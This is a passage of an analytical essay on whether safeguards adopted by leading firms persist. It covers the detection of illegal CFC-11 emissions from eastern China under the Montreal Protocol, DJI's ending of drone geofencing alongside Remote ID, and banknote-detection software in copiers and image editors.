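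Two other parts of the treaty gave the followers reasons to join. From 1990 richer members paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covered the extra cost of giving up these chemicals in poorer countries. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined and so accepted the ban, at least on paper, whereas other governments had largely declined to copy America's encryption controls.

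The ban also hurt the leading firms less than they had once feared. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Substitutes cost more to make, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Large chemical companies could expect to sell many of the replacements because they had research laboratories and patents that smaller rivals lacked. DuPont was probably also responding to the scientific evidence against CFCs, which was getting stronger. The ban created a market in which the leading firms had an advantage, whereas the futility view assumes that rules burden them.

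The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, but not emissions from existing products. In 2008 old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, a stock that scientists call the bank. This gas leaks out legally for decades, so to detect illegal production, scientists had to distinguish its emissions from a large and poorly measured leak.

### A decline that was too slow

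The concentration of CFC-11 in the air peaked in the early 1990s and then began to fall. Scientists expected it to fall faster after 2002, as production ended and the bank emptied. Instead it fell at a steady rate of about 2.1 parts per trillion a year for a decade, and then more slowly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that by 2015–2017 the concentration was falling by only 1.0 part per trillion a year.

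Most of the researchers worked at or with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. They had two further clues that someone was releasing more of it. The first was a growing difference in concentration between the hemispheres. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a gas released in the north builds up there first. The northern concentration exceeded the southern by 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 and by 2.9 in 2014–2017.

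The second clue came from Mauna Loa, a mountain observatory in Hawaii that receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. Some samples contained extra HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts. These two had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 started to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

Montzka and colleagues then examined whether a change in the circulation of the stratosphere could have slowed the destruction of CFC-11, making emissions look higher than they were. But when they simulated the atmosphere with constant emissions after 2012, the concentration fell faster than observed and the gap between the hemispheres did not widen. Circulation could explain only part of the estimated increase in emissions, perhaps as much as half.

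Faster leaks from old products were also unlikely to explain the rise in emissions, because the share of their remaining CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years. If demolishing old buildings were releasing the gas, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. But American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make a little CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not enough to explain the rise. The most likely remaining explanation was unreported new production.

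### From a concentration to an emission

To estimate emissions, scientists compare how fast the total amount in the air is changing with how fast nature destroys it. Let $G$ be the mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and $\tau$ its average lifetime in years. The annual emission $E$ is then approximately

$$E = \frac{dG}{dt} + \frac{G}{\tau}$$

The first term is the yearly change in the mass, which is negative when the concentration is falling. The second is the amount that breaks down each year.

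Suppose, in round numbers close to the real ones, that the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 with a lifetime of 55 years, so 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 48,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 52,000. If it falls by only 30,000, they must have released 70,000. Emissions can therefore rise by a third while the concentration keeps falling, and an inspector who checked only that CFC-11 was declining would miss the violation.

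The lifetime is a major source of uncertainty. If it were 50 years instead of 55, about 110,000 tonnes would break down each year. The two emission estimates would each rise by 10,000 tonnes, to 62,000 and 80,000, but the difference between them would still be 18,000. Chipperfield and colleagues explain that scientists are therefore more certain of a change in emissions over a few years than of the level in any one year.

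Regular shifts in tropical stratospheric winds can also distort the estimate for a single year by about 6,000 tonnes on average, and sometimes by 10,000. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. A distortion of 10,000 tonnes could hide most of such a rise or create the appearance of one. Averaging over three to five years largely solves the problem, but it delays confirmation of any change. A later analysis that corrected for these winds still found an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 7,000.

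### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Scientists can use remote stations to detect a rise in emissions, but to identify the country responsible, they need a station close enough to catch polluted air before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. In a 2019 study, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used two such stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

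Instruments at these stations record a fairly smooth background level of CFC-11, with short pulses above it when polluted air arrives. Researchers subtract the background and run a computer model of the winds backwards to find where each pulse came from. They start with a rough map of emissions, calculate what the stations should have measured if the map were correct, and adjust it until the calculated pulses resemble the measured ones.

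The instruments add very little error. Most of the uncertainty comes from modelling the winds, so Rigby's team compared several models and methods. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Using updated data, Chipperfield and colleagues put eastern China's share at 60%, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 100%.

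Emissions of carbon tetrachloride suggest that factories in eastern China were making CFC-11 as well as using it. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, some of which escapes. The region's emissions of the chemical rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to almost 11,000 in 2014–2017, then returned to about 6,000. The evidence is indirect, because carbon tetrachloride has other industrial uses, and worldwide emissions of it did not rise and fall in the same way.

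### Inside the foam industry

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, asked foam companies which chemicals they used. According to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*, it contacted 25 companies that made foam or its ingredients. Green Building Advisor's *China Is Alleged Source of Illegal Blowing Agent* reports that 18 of the 21 that answered confirmed using CFC-11.

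EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) says that these 18 companies were spread across ten provinces and that their executives described the practice as common. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* adds that the illegal producers hid their plants and moved them often, and that legal blowing agents were sometimes kept in stock only for show.

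Many foam makers had previously used HCFC-141b, a substitute for CFC-11 that does less damage to ozone. The Protocol was phasing out HCFC-141b too, and its supply had fallen. Global Insulation reports that EIA suggested up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have gone back to CFC-11 as a result. Drug producers also changed their ingredients when governments restricted the old ones, but these foam makers would have returned to one that was already illegal.

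Eighteen companies are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of a large industry, and EIA was campaigning for tougher enforcement. Its calculation that foam makers could explain most of the extra emissions is therefore less reliable than its evidence that some of them used CFC-11. Laboratory tests later confirmed that foam samples from companies in the investigation contained the gas. EIA also identified a plausible use for CFC-11, which atmospheric measurements alone could not reveal.

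### The fall in emissions

The Chinese government began inspecting factories in 2018 and found some illegal production and use. EIA reports that China's plastics industry association urged companies to boycott illegal blowing agents. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), China's later measures included new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products.

Two papers in 2021 showed that emissions had fallen sharply. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these annual averages in tonnes.

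| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The global figures have wide margins of error mainly because the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain. That uncertainty affects every period in much the same way, so the fall of 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019 is clearer than the table suggests. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global decline. The pandemic can't explain the decline, because emissions had fallen before the end of 2019.

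The public exposure in May 2018 probably contributed a good deal to the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some producers may have cut back before then. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, a gas that factories usually make together with CFC-11, fell sharply after 2016, and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride started to fall around 2017. Foam makers could have kept using their stocks of CFC-11 for a while, which would explain why emissions of that gas fell later.

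The damage to the ozone layer now looks limited. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions up to 2019 will delay its recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. If total emissions had continued at about 67,000 tonnes a year, stratospheric chlorine would have returned to its 1980 level about 7 years late over the middle latitudes and 20 years late over the poles.

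Some of the illegally produced CFC-11 has not yet escaped into the atmosphere. NOAA estimates that eastern China's products held about 75,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in 2019, possibly up to 112,000. The worldwide estimate ranges from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Most of it is probably in insulating foam, which will keep leaking for decades even if no more CFC-11 is produced.

### What nobody located

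Scientists never found the source of the rest of the increase, roughly 40% on the central estimate. Global emissions in 2018 were about as high as in the preceding years, although eastern China's had already begun to fall. Another region may still have been emitting the gas, but the estimates for single years are too uncertain to show this.

No one publicly identified enough factories to account for the emissions. Chinese inspectors found far less production than the atmospheric measurements implied. In a later briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, EIA said that official enforcement data neither explained the scale of the emissions nor matched EIA's own findings. But it acknowledged that China had introduced several nationwide measures to improve enforcement.

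The total amount of illegal production is also unknown, because monitoring stations measure only the gas that escapes. Factories lose perhaps 4% to 10% of CFC-11 while making it, and foam makers lose 17% to 50% while using it. The measurements imply average production of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, depending on these losses and on how much old products were leaking. Legal production in developing countries had peaked in the late 1990s at just under 50,000 tonnes a year. The illegal industry may therefore have been at least as large as the legal one that the Multilateral Fund had paid to close.

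### Detection without cooperation

A regulator can sometimes detect a violation without the violator's cooperation. The FDA needs a drug factory to answer its letters or let its inspectors in, but the CFC-11 producers' gas travelled to other countries, where instruments detected it.

This ability to detect violations supports the persistence view, since it helped protect the ban long after the original producers had left the business. But it relied on monitoring that began before the ban. NOAA started taking regular samples in 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol, and a second international network started the following year. Without those long records, a slight slowdown in the decline of CFC-11 would have been much harder to notice.

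Stopping the emissions still required China's cooperation after scientists had detected them. Wind models could narrow the source to two Chinese provinces but could not identify particular factories. Only the Chinese authorities could search buildings and close factories there, and they had reason to act because China was a party to the Montreal Protocol and the other parties were watching.

The system was also slow. Emissions started rising in 2013, but the public did not learn of it until 2018. NOAA researchers discussed the slowdown in CFC-11's decline at conferences in 2016, but they were still considering whether atmospheric changes were the cause. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage builds up gradually and the extra emissions were small compared with global emissions in the 1980s. Five years would be far too long for a contaminated medicine, or for any product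 that can do most of its harm in a week.

The remote stations sample air from the whole planet, so they would have detected the global increase wherever the factories were. Finding the region depended on where the monitors stood, since a station can usually locate emissions up to about 1,000 kilometres away. Having a station at Gosan, just downwind of eastern China, was partly luck, but scientists had also deliberately added stations near major industrial regions. Chipperfield and colleagues say that the networks can't reliably locate emissions in South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia. According to UNEP, the treaty's members have since asked its scientific advisers for ways to fill the gaps.

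CFC-11 emissions can be traced because the gas has virtually no natural sources, as scientists know from old air trapped in polar snow, and survives long enough to reach distant instruments. Many technologies leave no such trace. Copying a computer program, for example, releases nothing into the air. Even for gases, a violation is harder to prove when some emissions are legal and nobody knows exactly how large they should be. Researchers have detected continuing or renewed emissions of less common CFCs, including CFC-13 and CFC-112a, but Chemical Processing reports that they could not identify the sources.

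Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and a 2016 amendment added it to the Protocol. According to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry group's summary of the latest findings by the treaty's scientists, the world emitted 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more HFC-23 in 2023 than the available reports accounted for. The gap was about the same in 2022.

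## DJI's flight limits, Remote ID and open-source drone software

Monitoring stations detected CFC-11 without its producers' help. A small drone is much harder to detect unless its manufacturer has built something into it, so aviation regulators depend heavily on manufacturers, especially DJI, the largest. From 2013 DJI blocked its drones from flying in places such as airports, although no law required it to. It removed these blocks in the United States in January 2025.

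### How the geofence worked

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that a DJI drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of restricted zones. If the drone was in or near a restricted zone, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter. The geofence was a safeguard, like the banknote detectors in copiers, and it worked best on people who didn't know they were about to break a rule.

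DJI drew its first zones around airports, when governments had few rules for consumer drones. It added more in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crash-landed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). An update in November 2015 added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and sports stadiums. It also let owners unlock some zones by registering a phone number and a credit card, because some people have good reasons to fly there, such as an airline that might want to inspect its planes with a drone.

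In August 2015 drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport on three days in a row, and Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled. DJI's competitor 3D Robotics launched its own geofence in the same week as DJI's update, and Leswing quoted a lawyer who thought the industry hoped to hold off harsher legislation. Leswing suggested that the bill's failure might not matter, since manufacturers seemed ready to solve the problem themselves.

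DJI also had to decide where to draw the boundaries. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) found that DJI's zones restricted some areas for no safety benefit and left others with too little protection. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* reports that in October 2018 DJI replaced some of its circular zones with bow-tie shapes, which better cover runway approaches.

### From blocks to warnings

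DJI removed the blocks in Europe first. According to heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the change came in January 2024 in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany, in June 2024 in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg, and in January 2025 in the rest of the European Union. The American change took effect on 13 January 2025. Maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced DJI's own, and the old no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones". Pilots who enter one now get an alert that they can ignore.

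DJI (2025) gave three main reasons. Regulators now publish their own maps of restricted airspace, which they had not done in 2013. The law makes the pilot responsible for where a drone goes. Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, helps the authorities catch people who break the rules.

Many people suspected a political motive because DJI was facing a possible ban in the United States at the time, but the company denied having one, according to Digital Camera World's *DJI says dropping a drone safety feature in the US*. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier, which supports the denial, since a dispute with Washington gave it no reason to act in Europe. Still, a company that expects a ban has less to gain from pleasing the government planning it.

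Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the change a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

The timing looked especially bad because of an accident in Los Angeles the week before. A DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams hit a Canadair Super Scooper that was fighting wildfires, damaging its wing and temporarily grounding it. DJI had not yet removed its American geofence, so the collision is evidence of the geofence's limits rather than of the effects of removing it. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes one possible explanation, that a drone receives a new temporary restriction only if it is online before the flight. This account is second-hand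 and may not be what went wrong in this case.

DJI's geofence was voluntary, so the company was able to end it with a software update. If Schumer's bill had passed, geofencing would have been a legal duty, and DJI would have needed Congress to change the law first. DJI's size made this a serious weakness. Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone’s Mary Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI’s Geofencing Decision*, an interview with an executive at a counter-drone company, puts DJI's share at 70% to 80% of the drones operating in the United States. Nobody needed to persuade the rest of the industry to use geofencing while DJI used it, but no other company could make up for the loss when DJI stopped.

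DJI's case does not fit neatly with either view of rules on leaders. On the futility view, a safeguard will fail because users move to followers, but DJI still dominated the market when it removed the blocks. On the persistence view, some defaults last through inertia, and DJI's geofencing did last more than eleven years, though no law required it. The company ended geofencing when it decided that other people's rules had made the blocks unnecessary. Legislators and regulators might have seen Remote ID as an addition to geofencing, but it gave DJI a reason to drop the blocks.

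### Did it keep drones away from airports?

The best direct evidence on geofencing comes from a small study in Florida. In 2018 researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used DJI's detection equipment to record drone flights around Daytona Beach International Airport. They found far fewer flights in the zones with stricter geofencing, and concluded that zones did relatively little to deter pilots unless they restricted flying. In 2025 DJI replaced its blocks with warnings, a weaker form of geofencing.

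There are reasons to be cautious about that finding. The strictest zones lie beside runways, where common sense may also keep hobbyists away. The researchers couldn't explain how some drones flew inside a zone that should have required an unlocking code. Their sample was also small, and AOPA reports that the lead author, Ryan Wallace, would not claim it was nationally representative.

A former member of a counter-drone team writes in Commercial UAV News that the geofence never truly prevented anyone from flying in restricted airspace, since an owner could get an unlocking code or tamper with the drone. But he remembers dozens of occasions when his team watched a DJI drone switch on and off while its puzzled pilot tried to start the motors. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off. He expects more incursions now. In terms of the switching model described earlier,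 the geofence stopped casual users and only slightly inconvenienced determined ones.

Nobody appears to have measured and published how the removal affected incursions near airports in America or Europe. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA that Wallace also led, predicts an increase but says the actual effect is unknown. Its flight data end in November 2024, two months before the removal in America.

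Pilots' reports of drone sightings won't easily settle the question. The area around Daytona Beach produced 21 reports in about ten years. At a constant underlying rate of two a year, chance alone would produce four or more reports in about one year out of seven, so a real doubling at one airport would be hard to recognise. A better study could use the staggered European dates, for instance by comparing incidents in Germany during 2024 with those in countries where DJI kept the blocks until January 2025.

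### Remote ID

In January 2021 the FAA issued a rule requiring most drones to broadcast an identity signal, called Remote ID, which the agency describes as a digital licence plate. The signal is meant to help the authorities find the pilot, but it doesn't stop a drone from going anywhere, so DJI's change moved the emphasis from preventing bad flights to tracing them.

A drone with Remote ID transmits a unique identifier, its position, height and speed, and the time. If Remote ID is built in, the drone also transmits the position of the controller, and therefore of the pilot, while an add-on module transmits the takeoff location instead. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner. It shares that information with police and security agencies.

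The rule covers every drone that owners must register. It exempts drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less flown only for fun. The drone in Los Angeles was in this weight class, so it may not have been transmitting, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by "investigative means". Pilots of heavier drones can use one with Remote ID built in, attach a module, or fly without either at sites the FAA has approved for this. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023, though the FAA did not enforce the pilots' deadline until March 2024.

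FAA figures from April 2025, reported by ASSURE, show Remote ID on only about 40% of drone registrations. The share was 50% (207,665 of 415,095) for commercial and other non-recreational flying and 31% (139,166 of 456,169) for recreational flying. These figures cover registrations, not flights, so they could understate compliance if many of the older drones are not flown. They could also overstate it, because they leave out people who never registered.

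DJI's geofence may thus have reached more drones than the legal rule did, since 70% to 80% of drones in use is well above 40% of registrations, although the two percentages measure different things. A dominant firm can change most of a market quickly, while a legal rule has to reach hundreds of thousands of owners, many of whom bought their drones before the rule existed.

The signal also has to reach a receiver. The FAA first proposed that drones also send their data over the Internet, which would have made it available far away, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical difficulties. The remaining radio signal has a range of about ten miles at most, and the country has no unified network of receivers. If half of the drones entering restricted airspace broadcast and a receiver were in range of one in five, the authorities would record an identifier for only 10% of them.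 The share would be lower for the most serious cases, since people who mean harm are presumably the least likely to broadcast.

Police could do little with the signal at first. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. To learn who owned a drone, an officer had to ask one of the 25 FAA agents who covered the whole country, and they usually answered within 48 hours. Most drone flights last less than 35 minutes, so an answer two days later can still help to punish someone but can't help an officer watching a drone over a stadium.

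This has improved since. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that gives authorised users registration details directly, and the Department of Homeland Security has agreed terms for using it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part. In March 2026 the FAA showed state and local police an application for looking up drones flying nearby. GAO had recommended that Homeland Security plan the release of its own application for police. The department had expected to do this by August 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as unfinished.

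Remote ID has been more useful as a source of general information about drone flights. The ASSURE study used its signals to record thousands of flights around airports in Indiana and Florida, and found that about 22% of the activity was above the usual legal ceiling of 400 feet. It also recorded one drone taking off in Terre Haute and flying over a federal prison and a county jail, but could not determine whether the pilot had permission. Regulators previously had very little data of this kind, and they can use it to decide where the risks lie even without identifying pilots.

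### Home-built drones and open-source software

DJI's map of restricted zones came only with DJI's products, so it did not limit drones that ran other software. Hobbyists and companies can install free, open-source flight software such as ArduPilot and PX4 on aircraft they build themselves. The Embry-Riddle researchers pointed out in 2018 that geofencing was not standard even among firms that sold finished drones.

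Removing a flight limit from a drone's software takes some effort, and the person doing it knows that the limit exists. If the software never had a limit, even a careful pilot gets no warning of an airport they can't see. This difference may matter less in practice, because someone able to build a drone probably knows more about airspace than someone who has just bought one. The two cases also need different remedies. Regulators can require manufacturers to include a limit, but to stop owners from removing it, they need a ban on tampering or a tamper-resistant design.

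The open-source projects adopted Remote ID, and ArduPilot did so because American law was about to require it. In *ArduPilot RemoteID Support*, Tridgell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) told companies using the software that all new commercial drones would have to transmit the signal from September. ArduPilot announced support for it in test releases of version 4.2.3. The developers also wrote free transmitter software that runs on cheap circuit boards. Some modules that work with PX4, another open-source project, now come with this software installed, which makes it easier for PX4 users to comply.

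Even when flight software supports Remote ID, the builder must attach a transmitter for the drone to broadcast. ArduPilot's *Remote ID (aka Drone ID)* explains that protection against tampering requires a specially built version of the flight software, which then rejects non-compliant replacements. PX4's *Remote ID (Open Drone ID)* still describes its support as experimental and warns that version 1.14 may not meet the official specifications. A setting determines whether PX4 blocks takeoff without a working transmitter or only warns the pilot.

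The law therefore reached these followers through the people who sell and fly drones. A company that sells a finished drone in the United States has to include Remote ID whichever software it uses, and it needs software that supports it. A hobbyist who builds a drone at home also has to comply when flying it, but no seller or inspector checks the drone first.

### DJI after the American restrictions

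The US government has meanwhile been restricting DJI on national security grounds. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve devices that use radio, added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List, so new foreign models can't get the approval they need for sale. Shops may still import and sell the models the FCC had already approved, and owners may keep flying them (FCC, 2025).

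DJI is in a worse position than other foreign makers. A defence law had already required the FCC to list DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel by 23 December unless a national security agency cleared them. DJI asked for the required security audit several times in 2025, but no agency carried it out, according to PetaPixel's *The FCC Is Hearing Public Appeals to Its Decision* (2026). *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* notes that the two companies' drones would remain covered even if they moved production to America. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some products from other makers, including Parrot and Auterion, until the end of the year, but it exempted none of DJI's (TV Technology's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs* (2026)).

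The ban may already have pushed some DJI technology into other companies' products. Digital Camera World's *DJI lookalikes could soon get an even harsher ban than DJI itself* (2026) reports that the FCC accuses nine companies of using technology from DJI or other listed firms, and has proposed taking their existing products off the market. One of these products, the Skyrover X1, closely resembles the DJI Mini 4. If the FCC goes ahead, American shops could lose the lookalikes but continue to sell older DJI models.

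In August 2026, PetaPixel's *The FCC Is Weighing a Retroactive Ban on DJI Drones* (2026) described a proposal to stop sales of already approved foreign drones that the FCC considers "military-grade", a category that includes thermal cameras and crop sprayers. DJI replied that these are civilian tools. The FCC received more than 3,800 comments, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026).

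DJI has had one partial success in court, where appeal judges ordered a lower court to reconsider whether the company belongs on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). That ruling doesn't lift the FCC's restrictions, and in November the Pentagon opposed DJI's request for the FCC to reconsider them (Cole, 2026, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*).

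DJI has kept its worldwide lead, and for now Americans still have most of their DJI drones. Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* (2026) found in November that Americans could still buy most of the older models. But DJI can't replace these with new models, so its American share should shrink as they wear out, unless the policy changes. A restored DJI geofence would then cover fewer and fewer of the drones over American airports, while Remote ID would still apply to whatever people bought instead.

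## Banknote detection in copiers, printers and image software

Central banks persuaded makers of image software and equipment to build in a block on copying banknotes. It has lasted longer than DJI's flight limits, which ended when the company decided it no longer needed them. Adobe added the block to its image editor Photoshop in 2003, and the central banks have a contract to maintain the technology until the end of 2029.

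### Two separate systems

Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, usually disguised as part of the background. Some colour photocopiers detect this pattern and will not copy a page that contains it. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out what the circles were for and named them the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. On the US $20 note introduced in 2003, the circles are the zeros of small yellow "20"s.

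The Counterfeit Deterrence System is closed software that central banks give to makers of image programs and equipment to stop their products from capturing or reproducing protected notes. According to Currency News, it originated in a study group on colour copiers and scanners that the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up in the early 1990s. That group became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which runs the system today. The group's *About CBCDG* lists 36 central banks and note printing authorities from 35 countries as members.

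Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, developed the detection software. According to Currency News, the notes' artwork contains a watermark that the software detects. Digimarc (2022) announced the current contract, which began in January 2023.

Adobe told reporters that the system first appeared in Photoshop CS in October 2003 and that other software companies had adopted it earlier, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) showed that Photoshop did not depend on the circles that copiers detect, because it still recognised a £10 note after Murdoch had blanked them out. People had at first assumed that it did. Photoshop and a rival program, Paint Shop Pro, also gave the same results on the same borderline images, which suggested that they shared the same code. Murdoch found the letters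 DMRC, Digimarc's stock market symbol, in that code.

He also noticed that the programs classified ordinary pictures and unaltered notes quickly but took a few seconds longer on borderline images. He inferred that the software runs fast tests first and uses slower, presumably more accurate ones only when the results are inconclusive.

### Why manufacturers agreed

No law seems to require the system. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says several leading manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, and Adobe and Jasc, which made Paint Shop Pro, both called it optional. The case is therefore better evidence about norms among leading producers than about legal rules, though some firms may have adopted the system partly to avoid a law.

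The central banks had to persuade only a few large companies. Weinberg (2026), who once oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, describes the ordinary printer industry as fairly concentrated and hostile to customers who want to modify its products. He says he is not an expert on anti-counterfeiting systems.

Adoption was also a small burden on these companies. The central banks supplied the code free of charge, and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the group's representatives work with manufacturers to ensure that users notice no loss of speed. Hardly any honest customer needs to copy a banknote, whereas DJI's blocks sometimes stopped people who had permission to fly. Adobe, however, told Murdoch or the press that it had rejected earlier versions because they mistook too many other images for money.

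Central banks also have the advantage, rare among regulators, of designing the thing they want machines to recognise. They can add a mark to a new note solely for software to detect, so the software doesn't have to determine what a picture shows or why somebody wants it.

Free image editors don't include the module. Their developers publish the source code and let anyone change it, but Digimarc keeps its code secret even from Adobe, so a free program could not include the module and remain fully open. People can therefore get a comparable editor without the safeguard at no cost, which fits the futility view. But they still need to print the image, and some printers run their own check, so the missing safeguard matters less than it would if image editors were the only barrier.

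### Casual and determined users

Casual users, who give up when a safeguard blocks them, differ from determined users only in degree. The same person may give up when copying a banknote as a joke but persist when there is money to be made.

The National Research Council's 2007 report, *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes*, divided counterfeiters into five classes: primitive, opportunist, petty criminal, professional criminal and state-sponsored. Detection in office equipment should have the most effect on opportunists, who may try counterfeiting only because they have access to a good copier, and less on professional gangs that have their own printing presses.

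Stopping only casual users is worthwhile if the harm they would have done exceeds the cost to everybody else. Leaving aside the cost of building the safeguard, the condition is

$$A \times c \times h > J \times f \times k$$

where $A$ is the number of people who attempt misuse, $c$ the share who give up for good, and $h$ the harm each of them would have done. On the other side, $J$ is the number of lawful jobs, $f$ the share that the safeguard wrongly blocks, and $k$ the cost of each mistake.

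Suppose that 10,000 people a year try to copy money and that banknote detection makes half of them give up. If each of those people would have passed five fake $20 notes, detection prevents $500,000 in losses a year. Suppose also that people do 100 billion lawful jobs a year and that each one wrongly blocked costs $10. If detection blocks one lawful job in ten million, the mistakes cost $100,000 a year. If it blocks one in a million, they cost $1 million, which is more than the losses it prevents.

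A safeguard against casual misuse can therefore be worth having if it rarely blocks legitimate use. The banknote software seems to meet that condition. Murdoch could not get it to flag anything other than a banknote, and he concluded that it was designed to let some notes through rather than block innocent images. The arithmetic also leaves out a benefit to casual users, some of whom avoid a criminal record.

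### What the counterfeiting figures show

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that the overall level of counterfeiting remains low. This is weak evidence that the software works, because counterfeiting might have been low without it.

In the United States, counterfeiters moved to digital equipment despite the safeguards. According to the Secret Service, digitally printed notes made up less than 1% of the counterfeits found in the country in 1995 and nearly 60% by 2014, a decade after Adobe adopted the system. Detection didn't prevent this shift but may have slowed it, since home printers became much cheaper and better over the same period. A rising share can also reflect a decline in older methods, and the figures don't count would-be counterfeiters who gave up when a copier blocked them.

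The European figures look better but are no easier to interpret. According to the European Central Bank, the number of counterfeit euro notes withdrawn from circulation fell from 899,000 in 2015 to 554,000 in 2024. The detection system was already more than ten years old when this fall began, so its introduction is an unlikely cause. Between 2013 and 2019 the bank introduced a new series of notes that are harder to imitate. Europeans have also been using less cash in shops, which gives counterfeiters fewer chances to pass a fake.

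Central banks could learn more by comparing digital counterfeits of notes that carry the watermark with those of similar notes that don't. This would be difficult, because a bank that redesigns a note usually adds several security features at once. The system probably stops some casual counterfeiting, but these totals can't show how much.

### Secrecy, lawful copies and tracking dots

The group says that its software does not track anyone and that independent tests have confirmed this. Users can't check because the code is secret. In 2004, a Federal Reserve spokeswoman refused to say how many companies had adopted the system, citing confidentiality agreements. Keeping the detection method from counterfeiters is a good reason to hide the code, but a much weaker reason to hide which products contain it.

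The software can also block people who are doing nothing wrong. American law allows colour pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and much smaller or larger than real notes, and designers sometimes need such pictures for advertisements or book covers. The software recognises the note but can't determine how the designer will use it. Its error message directs users to a website where the central banks explain each country's rules.

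Tracking dots raise a more serious privacy problem. Many colour laser printers add a grid of yellow dots, too small to notice, to every page so that investigators can trace a counterfeit to the machine that printed it. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

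The banknote detector does not affect ordinary pages, but tracking dots mark all of them, including an anonymous complaint about an employer. In 2017 a news site published scans of a secret document that the American contractor Reality Winner had leaked, and outsiders read the printer's serial number and the printing time from the dots. The FBI said it found her through other evidence, chiefly records of who had printed the document. The dots may therefore have added little to the investigation, but they could matter more where an employer keeps no such records.

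### The 3D-printer bills

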